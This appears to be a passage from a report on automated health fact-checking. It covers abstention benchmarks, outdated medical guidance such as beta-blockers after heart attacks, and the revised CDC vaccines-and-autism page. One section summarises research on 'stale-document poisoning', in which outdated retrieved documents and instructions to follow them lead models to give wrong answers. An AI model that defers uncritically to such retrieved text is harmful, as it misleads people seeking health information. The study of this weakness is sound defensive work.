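For unexplained conflicts, 69% of the failed answers did not settle on a main conclusion, and only about 1.5% misread the evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest agreement. In 42% of its failures, it instead chose a conclusion that one of the studies supported but the reviewers had not preferred.

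A health service should not treat all of these failures as errors. The reviewers kept only questions where they thought one conclusion was clearly better supported, so a model loses marks for reporting that the studies disagree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other conclusions can have partial support. Many of the questions also concern cells or animals rather than treatments for patients. The low scores may also understate what the models can do, since GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning turned off and Gemini 3.6 Flash ran with reasoning set to the minimum.

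In a separate test, the models had to identify the type of conflict themselves, and they classified 35% of the unexplained conflicts as explained by study conditions. This error is more worrying for fact-checking because a system that makes it could report that a treatment works for one group and not another when the studies don't show that.

When studies conflict, a sensible first step is to check whether they differ in patients, dose or outcome, and to give separate verdicts if that difference explains the conflict. One document may also be out of date. If neither explains the conflict, the system can compare the quality of the studies. If their quality is similar, it should return "not enough evidence" and record that the studies conflict.

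### False claims that no document refutes

PUBHEALTH, Kotonya and Toni's data set, includes the claim that children who watch at least 30 minutes of the cartoon *Peppa Pig* a day have a 56% higher probability of developing autism. The data set's explanation is that people were sharing news of a nonexistent Harvard study by a nonexistent scientist. The correct label is "false", but a search of the medical literature finds nothing to contradict the claim, because researchers had no reason to test it. The search might instead return papers on screen time and autism, which a weak system could misclassify as support.

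Glockner and colleagues argue that this problem is common. They studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had handled 100 false or misleading claims, and set aside 25 that needed other methods, such as image analysis. The fact-checkers had refuted the other 75 as follows:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source material behind it did not support it | 35 |
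| Found evidence that the claim itself could not be true | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 |

Most automated systems look only for evidence against the claim itself, which was enough for 20 of the 75 claims. For 49 others, the fact-checkers needed to know where the claim came from. One was the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No document stated that vaccine production would spare the sharks, but the fact-checkers found that the claim rested on a false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil obtained from sharks.

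Glockner and colleagues describe this as a circular problem for software. A document about squalene is useful only to someone who already knows that the shark claim depends on squalene, which the claim's wording doesn't reveal. Similarly, the *Peppa Pig* claim as worded in PUBHEALTH does not mention Harvard, so a system given only the claim cannot check whether the study exists.

Misinformation can also outnumber corrections online. Glockner and colleagues examined search results for another 100 false or misleading claims, after software had found no leaked verdicts in those results. For 35 of the claims, the results included misinformation that supported the claim. Only 15 had refuting evidence that did not come from an earlier fact-check. Counting supporting and refuting documents would be especially unreliable for such claims.

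The argument applies more strongly to rumours than to ordinary questions about treatments. The 75 claims covered all subjects, and fact-checkers chose them partly because they were spreading or harmful. Popular treatments are more likely to have trials that can refute claims about them. Medical experts found enough evidence to refute 125 of HealthFC's 750 claims.

Later systems have only partly solved the problem. CER searches only PubMed, so it can't trace a rumour to its source. OpenFC, the search agent built by Wang and colleagues, can search the web for evidence on both sides, but it is instructed to answer "not enough evidence" when it can't find reliable evidence. It would probably give that verdict on the *Peppa Pig* claim if no fact-check were available. That answer is cautious, but it omits the most useful fact, that the study is fictitious.

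A better approach is to keep the original post and split it into two claims. The first is that a Harvard study linked watching *Peppa Pig* to autism. The system can search for the paper and its author in PubMed and on Harvard's website. A study with such a striking result would almost certainly leave a record, so a thorough search that finds none is good evidence against this claim. The second claim is that watching the show raises the risk of autism. The verdict on that claim is "not enough evidence", with a note that its only known source does not exist.

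### How often current systems abstain

The correct verdict for more than half of HealthFC's claims is "not enough evidence", so the data set is a good test of abstention. Wang and colleagues reported results for several systems in September 2026. The table shows how many claims each system got right, calculated from their results for each label.

| System | Supported, of 202 | Refuted, of 125 | Not enough evidence, of 423 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
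|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no search | 170 | 37 | 254 | 61.5% | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 162 | 62 | 195 | 55.9% | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 168 | 39 | 14 | 29.5% | 0.302 |
| OpenFC | 182 | 80 | 168 | 57.3% | 0.565 |
| Always "not enough evidence" | 0 | 0 | 423 | 56.4% | 0.240 |

With web search, GPT-5.4 caught 25 more false claims but correctly abstained on 59 fewer, which is why its accuracy fell while its macro-F1 hardly changed. A likely reason for the lost abstentions is that confident answers to almost any health question can be found on the open web, even when medical experts consider the question unsettled.

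Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never abstained. It returned "not enough evidence" for about 42 claims and was correct on 14 of them. It labelled roughly 467 claims "supported", more than twice the correct number.

Of the systems in the table, OpenFC correctly identified the most supported and refuted claims. Its F1 was 0.69 for "supported", 0.46 for "refuted" and 0.54 for "not enough evidence". The score for "refuted" is low because OpenFC gave about 220 claims that label and was right about only 80 of them. A health service that published all these verdicts would wrongly reject about 140 claims, some of them true.

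CER's score of 0.70 on HealthFC is not comparable with OpenFC's 0.565. Barone and colleagues trained CER's classifier on about 450 HealthFC claims and tested it on 151 others, so it could learn how often the experts abstained. Wang and colleagues did not train OpenFC on HealthFC and tested it on all 750 claims.

A cutoff at the claim's release date and a list of blocked sites kept leaked evidence out of the test, but these rules applied only to OpenFC and the other agents that used its search tools. GPT-5.4 used its provider's own web search, so it may have found published verdicts. The list blocks 29 fact-checking domains, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and any web address containing a phrase such as "/fact-check", but leaves other pages from general news sites available. It also omits Medizin transparent, the Austrian site from which HealthFC's claims come, so only the date cutoff keeps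 OpenFC from finding the site's answers.

### Deciding when to abstain

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested a rule that gives a firm verdict only when two models agree. They paired their NLI model with each of three small language models, and the system returned "not enough evidence" when the two disagreed. This lowered macro-F1 for all three language models, including the best, Qwen3 8B, which fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The rule corrected 11 of Qwen's wrong verdicts but replaced 133 correct ones with "not enough evidence".

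The rule failed because the NLI model was much weaker than Qwen, which was right in about three quarters of their disagreements. The rule also treated disagreement between the models as a lack of evidence, although one of them may have misread a clear study.

Agreement between the two models is still a useful sign that a verdict is correct. When Qwen and the NLI model agreed, their verdict was correct for 91% of claims, compared with 81% for Qwen overall. A health service could publish those verdicts and send the rest to a person, but the models agreed on only 31% of claims, so people would still have to check more than two thirds. A second model of similar quality to Qwen would probably agree with it more often, though the two may also make the same mistakes.

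The threshold for abstaining should depend on how much harm a wrong verdict could cause. A service might accept 70% of the weight for a claim about a harmless herbal tea, but require 90% and a clinician's approval before supporting a claim that a supplement can replace a cancer drug.

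## Checking whether the evidence still applies

A genuine medical document can still give advice that no longer holds, like the 2001 leaflet on peanuts. Outdated advice can lead to a wrong verdict in three ways. A language model may repeat old guidance from its training, a search may return an old document, or the model may apply only part of the new guidance in its prompt. A builder needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ. For example, adding a search can make up for outdated training, but it makes matters worse if it returns an old document.

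### A verdict that changed: beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. For decades they were a mainstay of treatment after a heart attack, and most patients took them for life, according to EBSCO's *Beta-Blockers After Myocardial Infarction (MI) in Patients With Low/Normal Ejection Fraction (EF)*. In *Bêtabloquants et infarctus du myocarde*, the cardiologist FZores (2025) traces the advice to a 1982 trial and to a 1999 analysis that pooled 82 randomised trials with more than 50,000 patients. In that analysis, beta-blockers lowered deaths in the two years after a heart attack by 23%. The 1999 paper already raised the question of whether the benefit would last once doctors had drugs to reopen blocked arteries.

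The advice is now in doubt for people with preserved heart function, defined here as an ejection fraction of 50% or more. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Beta-blockers have a well-established benefit when it is below 40%, so a system that drops heart function from the claim can't give a correct verdict.

*Beta Blockers to Improve Post-MI Outcomes in Patients Without HF* (Roten, Mounsey and Paulus, 2026) summarises two large trials from the same 2025 issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose results seemed to disagree. In REBOOT, which enrolled 8,438 patients in Spain and Italy, beta-blockers made no significant difference to deaths, repeat heart attacks or hospital stays for heart failure. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which enrolled 5,574 patients in Denmark and Norway, 14.2% of those on beta-blockers died or had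 a major cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of those not taking them.

That November, *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled the records of 17,801 patients from five trials, including those two. All the patients had an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no other reason to take beta-blockers. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of patients on beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not on them. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast such events occur in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference, was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07).

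A checkable claim would be "After a heart attack, beta-blockers lower the risk of death, another heart attack or heart failure in people with an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no other reason to take them." Its verdict depends on the date:

| Date of the question | Best evidence at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2010 | The 1999 analysis of 82 trials | Supported, with a note that it covered heart attack patients in general and many older treatments |
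| 1 December 2025 | The pooled analysis of five recent trials | Refuted |

The verdict "refuted" depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction. The confidence interval still allows a 13% reduction, or about one event fewer per 100 patients over the follow-up period. But the interval for deaths alone, 0.89 to 1.21, rules out a reduction close to the old 23%. In October 2025, when two new trials appeared to conflict and there was no pooled analysis, "not enough evidence" would have been a reasonable verdict.

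The claim "Guidelines recommend beta-blockers for these patients" needs its own verdict, because guidelines change more slowly than evidence. In January 2026, *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* still described current guidelines as recommending the drugs after a heart attack regardless of ejection fraction. The cardiologist Michelle O'Donoghue notes in ConsultantLive's *Gray Areas and Controversies in the 2025 ACS Guidelines* that further beta-blocker trials appeared after the US guideline was finalized.

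Australia's 2025 guideline is closer to the new evidence. According to The Medical Republic's *Freshly hatched acute coronary syndrome guideline*, it recommends beta-blockers for people with reduced heart function, but reports no reduction in deaths or heart attacks for those with preserved function who have early angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries). In the UK, according to Primary Care Notebook, the 2020 guideline advises against offering beta-blockers to people with preserved function more than 12 months after a heart attack, unless they have another reason to take them. The verdict on what guidelines recommend is therefore "mixed", although the claim about the drugs' effects is "refuted".

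A system should also tell readers that neither verdict is advice to stop taking beta-blockers. The pooled trials compared taking them with not taking them after a recent heart attack, and did not test whether patients who have taken them for years should stop.

### When the model's memory is out of date

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (May 2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues tested how much medical guidance language models had learned and whether the models knew when it applied. They used software to match successive versions of guidelines from the same organisation and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points that had changed. Each question offered the current answer, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

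GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%, compared with 54.9% and 25.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o chose the current answer only 45.0% of the time, but it chose "I don't know" for 36.7% of questions and the outdated answer for just 7.6%. This makes it better for fact-checking than its accuracy suggests, because "I don't know" can trigger a search, while a confident outdated answer gives no sign that one is needed.

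Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date of the newest text in a model's training data. A model can still lack guidance issued before that date. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that new guidance appears in fewer training documents than guidance that people have cited for years. For a model trained in 2026, the training data would probably include decades of textbooks with the old advice on beta-blockers and far fewer papers against it.

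Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found a similar pattern in 12 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o were both right every time on medical advice that had changed years earlier, but their accuracy on recent changes was 87% and 76%, respectively. The recent questions may also have been harder, since the two sets covered different topics.

When Guan and colleagues asked models what an older guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidance. They also asked about the same statements for every year from 2000 to 2026, to see whether a model's answers would switch when the guideline changed. GPT-5 switched at the right point in about 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. A fact-checker who wants to know whether a 2015 post was correct at the time should therefore look up the 2015 guideline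 rather than rely on a model's recall.

Search only partly solves the problem of outdated evidence. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with each of two sets of search tools, and its accuracy on current guidance rose by 5.6 percentage points with one and fell by 3.2 with the other. In one failure they examined, the system found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that may have conflicted with it.

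A Google team obtained similar results with newer models. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, wrote 630 patient scenarios about advice that *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. Another model graded the answers. Without help, seven Gemini models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the revised text raised it by 15.0. Every model did worse with the old text than with no text.

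### When the search returns an old document

Ahmed and colleagues studied that last effect in September 2026. They call it stale-document poisoning, although nobody has tampered with the documents. Their benchmark contains 317 reversals, or questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each reversal, they wrote a current and an outdated document in the same format, based on official sources that carry dates.

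Their first measure is the poisoning rate. It counts only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, so it leaves out errors that the model would have made anyway:

poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong with the outdated document / all correct answers without a document

Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of them wrong after reading one outdated document per question, a poisoning rate of 0.89. They used prompts that told models to follow the document, so the rate may be lower with a neutral prompt.

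Prompt wording had a large effect on two smaller models. The researchers varied the label on the medical documents and whether they told the models to follow a document when it conflicted with what the models had learned.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label, no instruction to follow | 30% | 37% |
| Labelled "most current", no instruction to follow | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral label, told to follow | 66% | 75% |
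| Labelled "most current", told to follow | 66% | 76% |

These percentages come from only 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen, but the instruction had a clear effect. With the neutral label, it made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none.

Larger models were no safer. When told to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B got 58 of the 64 medical questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and Qwen2.5 72B got 47 of 55 wrong. Poisoning rates were lower in the other fields, ranging from 17% to 62%, and were lowest in software.

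When given current documents, the same models corrected 97% to 100% of their medical errors. The usual RAG instruction to answer from the retrieved passages makes an outdated passage more harmful, but without that instruction the model could fall back on its memory, which may be just as outdated.

### Why a publication date is not enough

An obvious remedy is to show the model the dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old advice stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave each model the old document twice, once with a question date before the advice stopped applying and once with one after. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second.

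Their second measure, the applicability gap, shows how far a model does this:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

A gap of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the date made no difference. The researchers repeated the test with the expiry date stated in the prompt, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
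|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases when given only dates, and in all 50 when given a stated expiry. For the beta-blocker claim, stating an expiry would mean adding "This advice stopped applying in November 2025" to a leaflet marked "2011".

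The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the model is given the expiry date and only has to compare two dates, which ordinary software can do without error. Somebody first has to find that date, and they can't infer it from the document's age, since some advice from 1990 is still good and some from 2024 has expired.

Ahmed and colleagues also took pairs of prompts that differed only in the question date and, inside the two large models, copied the internal representation of the date from one prompt to the other. This shifted the model's preference almost completely to the other answer, so the date can directly control the answer. They ran this test only on cases where the model already switched answers correctly.

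Asking a model whether a document is out of date is also an unreliable safeguard. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents "superseded", but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Labelling a document superseded did not stop the model from being misled by it when answering questions in a separate prompt. Of 53 questions it could answer correctly without a document, it got 35 wrong after reading text it had labelled superseded.

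### Ranking newer documents higher

Another remedy is to reorder the search results before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a date-aware re-ranker that scores each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about replacing earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose a collection covers 2000 to 2025, and a 2010 leaflet on beta-blockers has a similarity of 0.90. Its recency is 10/25, or 0.40, so its score, the average of the two, is 0.65. A 2025 analysis with a similarity of 0.80 has a recency of 1 and scores 0.90, so it ranks above the leaflet. But if a website republishes the leaflet with a 2025 date, the leaflet scores 0.95 and ranks first again.

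In the test, each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone:

| Field and model | Similarity only | Date-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |

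The smallest gain, for Qwen on medicine, was not statistically significant. More than half of the answers in every row were still wrong, so re-ranking can't be the only safeguard. Without dates, the gains nearly disappeared, and with incorrect dates the re-ranker never chose the current document.

The study has other limits. Each document is about one line of text, giving a year and a recommendation. A real guideline contains reasons, exceptions and references, which could make old advice either easier to recognise or more persuasive. GPT-4o graded the written answers, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 200. The annotators were PhD students, who compared each answer with the reference answers and did not assess the medical content themselves. The test of expiry dates covered only Qwen and Llama models that are now old.

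The benchmark also assumes that each question has one current answer. Ahmed and colleagues give routine beta-blockers for patients with preserved heart function as an example of standard advice that was later withdrawn or narrowed. But as the guidelines above show, the evidence on that question has changed more than the official advice. A model that correctly reports this disagreement could therefore lose marks.

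### When the model applies only part of the new guidance

A system may find the right document and still give an incomplete answer. Suppose an old guideline recommends beta-blockers for everyone after a heart attack, and its replacement recommends them only for people with reduced heart function or another reason to take them. The answer "Beta-blockers are no longer routine after a heart attack" reflects the change but leaves out the people who still need the drug.

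Zeng, Zhan and colleagues measured this in October 2026 in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They built ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. In the main test, a model received the old recommendation and the supporting evidence from the new guideline and had to write the updated recommendation.

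GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it got the direction of the change right, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the new recommendation. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
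| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, left something out or got something wrong in about one in five of the answers where it had recognised the change. Google's MedGemma had the problem too, despite its medical training.

GPT-5 had also extracted the changes from the guidelines and checked them, so its errors could have affected both the questions and the grades. Zeng and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade all of Qwen3 4B's answers. The difference between how often Qwen3 4B recognised a change and how often it fully applied it was 31.4 percentage points, nearly the same as the 32.3 points under GPT-5's grading.

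Two surgeons then graded 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 277 recognised the change, 238 were clinically correct and 156 (52.0%) applied the change fully. GPT-5 judged that 57.3% of the same answers applied it fully. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some types of change, so these rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

The surgeons judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong and the other 83 acceptable. They judged only one complete answer clinically wrong. Checking for missing parts would therefore catch nearly all the clinical errors in this sample, but it would also flag the 83 incomplete but acceptable answers.

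Among the hardest changes for Qwen3 4B were those where a guideline had replaced one recommendation with another. The model recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied only 41.1%, whereas it fully applied 72.0% of removals. Its answers kept old content most often, 10.7% of the time, when the strength of a recommendation had changed. Such an error could turn "may be considered" back into "is recommended" and affect the verdict on a claim.

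When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the new evidence barely changed, at 59.3%. Most failures therefore probably come from leaving out new evidence rather than keeping old advice.

Part of the gap may come from the test's prompt, which asked for a direct and concise recommendation and could have encouraged models to drop exceptions. Models were also less likely to preserve longer recommendations intact. In a separate test, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini models followed short structured excerpts better than the full reference articles they came from. A fact-checking system can apply both findings by giving the model only the relevant recommendation, with its conditions, and asking for each condition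 by name.

### Keeping a verdict current

The beta-blocker documents show why a system has to store more than one date for each source.

| Document | Issued | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| UK guideline | November 2020 | The 2020 review of beta-blockers covered only people with reduced heart function |
| US guideline | February 2025 | Literature search ended in April 2024 |
| Australian guideline | 2025 | Studies accepted up to November 2024 |
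| Pooled analysis | November 2025 | Five recent trials |
| Roten and colleagues' review | April 2026 | Cites the two large 2025 trials but not the pooled analysis |

A system that sorted these sources by issue date, newest first, would start with Roten and colleagues, who call the evidence mixed and advise clinicians to follow local recommendations. The pooled analysis is five months older but answers the question about preserved function more directly. Similarly, Brieger, Cullen and colleagues (2026) published their summary of the Australian guideline, *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025*, in February 2026, 15 months after the guideline stopped accepting new studies.

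The following steps deal with all three kinds of failure:

1. Record when a document was issued, when its evidence search ended, when it expired and when somebody last checked it. A "last updated" date is a poor substitute. The change log from NICE (2020), the body that issues the UK guideline, shows that the latest change, in December 2024, only added links.

2. Search for a successor. NICE lists the documents that its guideline replaces, and the abstract of the 2025 US guideline on acute coronary syndromes (heart attacks and unstable angina) also names earlier guidance that it retires. Software can use such statements to mark the older documents as expired. A search for the issuing body, the topic and words such as "update" or "replaces" can find successors that the system doesn't yet have.

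3. Search for newer evidence even if there is no successor. Brieger and colleagues set no date for the next Australian update because it depends on funding, so the latest guideline may stay in place long after the evidence has changed. The search should start from the date when the guideline's own evidence search ended and look for systematic reviews and large trials.

4. Remove expired documents before the model reads the evidence, unless the question is about the past. If an old document has to stay, the prompt should state when its advice stopped applying.

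5. Ask the model for an answer without documents too, and compare the two. If they differ, either the memory or the document may be out of date, so the system should repeat the search for a successor. Nobody in these studies tested this check, and it won't catch cases where both are old.

6. Compare the draft verdict with the new recommendation part by part: who it applies to, the dose or threshold, the strength of the advice and any exceptions.

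7. Put a date on the verdict and name the evidence behind it. For the beta-blocker claim, a stored entry could read: "Refuted as of 1 December 2025, for people with an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no other reason to take beta-blockers. Based on a pooled analysis of five trials. Some guidelines still recommend the drugs."

8. Recheck the verdict when a source expires, when a journal retracts a study behind it or when a large new trial appears. This is only possible if the system stores which documents each verdict relied on. A fixed review date catches changes that these alerts miss, and it should come sooner for topics where trials are under way.

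Builders should also test the system with outdated documents. For each of a few dozen recommendations that have changed, they can supply the old document, the new one and then both, and count how often the verdict is right. Most of the models in Ahmed and colleagues' study would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that included only current documents.

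## When official health sources change or disagree

Preferring the newest page from an official body works when new research prompted the change, as it did for beta-blockers. The rule assumes that the body's specialists wrote the page and revised it because the evidence had changed. Both assumptions failed in November 2025 for a page on vaccines and autism from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency.

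### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The December 2024 version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* stated that studies had shown "no link" between receiving vaccines and developing autism. Its sources included 2004 and 2012 reviews by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government. The version of 19 November 2025 opens by reversing this message. CDC now calls its earlier statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out that vaccines given in infancy cause autism. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

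The health department justified the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* quotes a spokesman who called the change "a common-sense update". CDC officials told CBS that political appointees had made it without consulting the agency's specialists, who had been involved in earlier changes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later said he had ordered it himself.

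The change was not based on any new finding of a link. The newest official review on the page, from 2021, found no new studies on autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTaP). The page also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines. Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted* reports that this study found no link with chronic diseases in children, and that the journal refused Kennedy's request to retract it. The CDC page instead uses a few less favourable figures from the study's supplement. When researchers compare many subgroups and diagnoses, some differences will look significant by chance.

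Scientific bodies objected immediately. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries that included more than 5.6 million people. The Transmitter reported similar objections from the Coalition of Autism Scientists and the Autism Science Foundation.

The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk. The original footnote, still in the CDC's April 2026 version, attributed this to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and Cassidy agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. Funk (2026) notes in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the "not evidence-based" claim remained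 on the page. It was still there in September. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by August Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

### How a retrieval system would handle the page

In this hypothetical example, a user submits the claim "Vaccines cause autism" in late 2026. The system ranks documents with Ahmed and colleagues' date-aware formula, including its bonus for wording about replacing earlier advice. The documents date from 2000 to 2026, and the similarity scores are invented.

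| Document | Similarity | Recency | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC page, revised in 2026 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Meta-analysis of vaccines and autism, 2014 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Institute of Medicine review, 2012 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.63 |

The meta-analysis matches the claim best, but the CDC page ranks first by a wide margin. The page gets full marks for recency because it was revised in July, though the revision changed only a footnote. A list of approved sites would not help, because almost any such list would include the CDC. A live search would not return the old version, because the new one replaced it at the same web address.

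The verdict then depends on which passage the system picks from the page:

| Passage | Likely verdict on "Vaccines cause autism" |
|---|---|
| The heading, without its footnote | Refuted |
| The key point that studies have not ruled out a link | Not enough evidence |
| The description of a study that found a threefold risk after the hepatitis B vaccine | Supported |
| The reviews of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | Refuted, for that vaccine |

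Other CDC pages could add to the confusion. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that, just after the change, a page for parents still described studies as showing "no relationship between vaccines and autism".

A check of the underlying studies would start with the source of the threefold risk, a 2010 study of hepatitis B vaccination in boys that a journal retracted on 21 May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* reports that the study included only 31 autism cases and that the retraction notice criticised the study's conclusion for suggesting causality. The study's two authors disagreed with the retraction. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found that the CDC page still cited the study after the July revision.

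Simple software could miss this because the page's four numbered references are all reviews, so checking them against a database of retractions would not find the 2010 study. The system would have to find the study in the 2014 review and check whether it had been retracted. In that review, it would also find that the reviewers had judged the evidence insufficient to show a link, even before the retraction.

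The next step is to split the claim by vaccine. For MMR, according to the page itself, official reviews found no association, with high strength of evidence. For DTaP, the reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 all found too little evidence to accept or reject a link. These three reviews are not fully independent, because the 2014 review relied on the 2012 one and the 2021 update found nothing new.

A fact-checking system should report the lack of direct studies on whether DTaP causes autism. But that lack is not evidence that it does, and some indirect evidence suggests that it does not. A 2013 CDC study found that, in their first two years, children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response.

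The system also has to apply the same standard of evidence to both sides. The CDC page discounts the MMR studies because they are observational, yet it supports a possible link partly by noting that autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines rose over the same decades, which is much weaker observational evidence. No safety claim could meet a standard that requires every possible effect to be "ruled out", since a study can only exclude effects above a certain size. A reasonable verdict on the general claim is "refuted", with a note that direct evidence on some individual vaccines is limited.

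### What the new wording did to readers

A fact-checking system that repeats the CDC's wording may also reproduce its effects on readers. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (Böhm, Schneider and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports an online experiment with 2,989 US adults. One group read the earlier CDC statement, a second read the revised one and a third read neither. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

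People who read the revised statement thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to be vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more sympathetic to selective citation and unrealistic demands for evidence, according to *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, a press release from BNITM, a co-author's institute. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar regardless of political affiliation.

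The experiment measured intentions shortly after people read a statement, so it can't show how many later skipped a vaccine. It also presented the statement as the CDC's own message, and a chatbot's paraphrase might have a weaker or stronger effect. The agency's name may matter, since KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources.

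The researchers do not want health agencies to hide uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen (2026), where one of them works, says agencies should present uncertainty proportionately and in the context of the whole body of evidence. For a fact-checking system, then, "not enough evidence" is not automatically the cautious verdict. When many good studies agree, that verdict can mislead readers as much as a wrong verdict of "supported".

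### America.gov, a chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Céline Gounder, an epidemiologist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026).

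A test of this kind needs one score for whether each answer matches the official page it cites and another for whether it fits the evidence. A chatbot that accurately repeated the CDC's statement on autism would meet the first standard but not the second. A single "accuracy" score would not show whether the error came from the model or from its sources.

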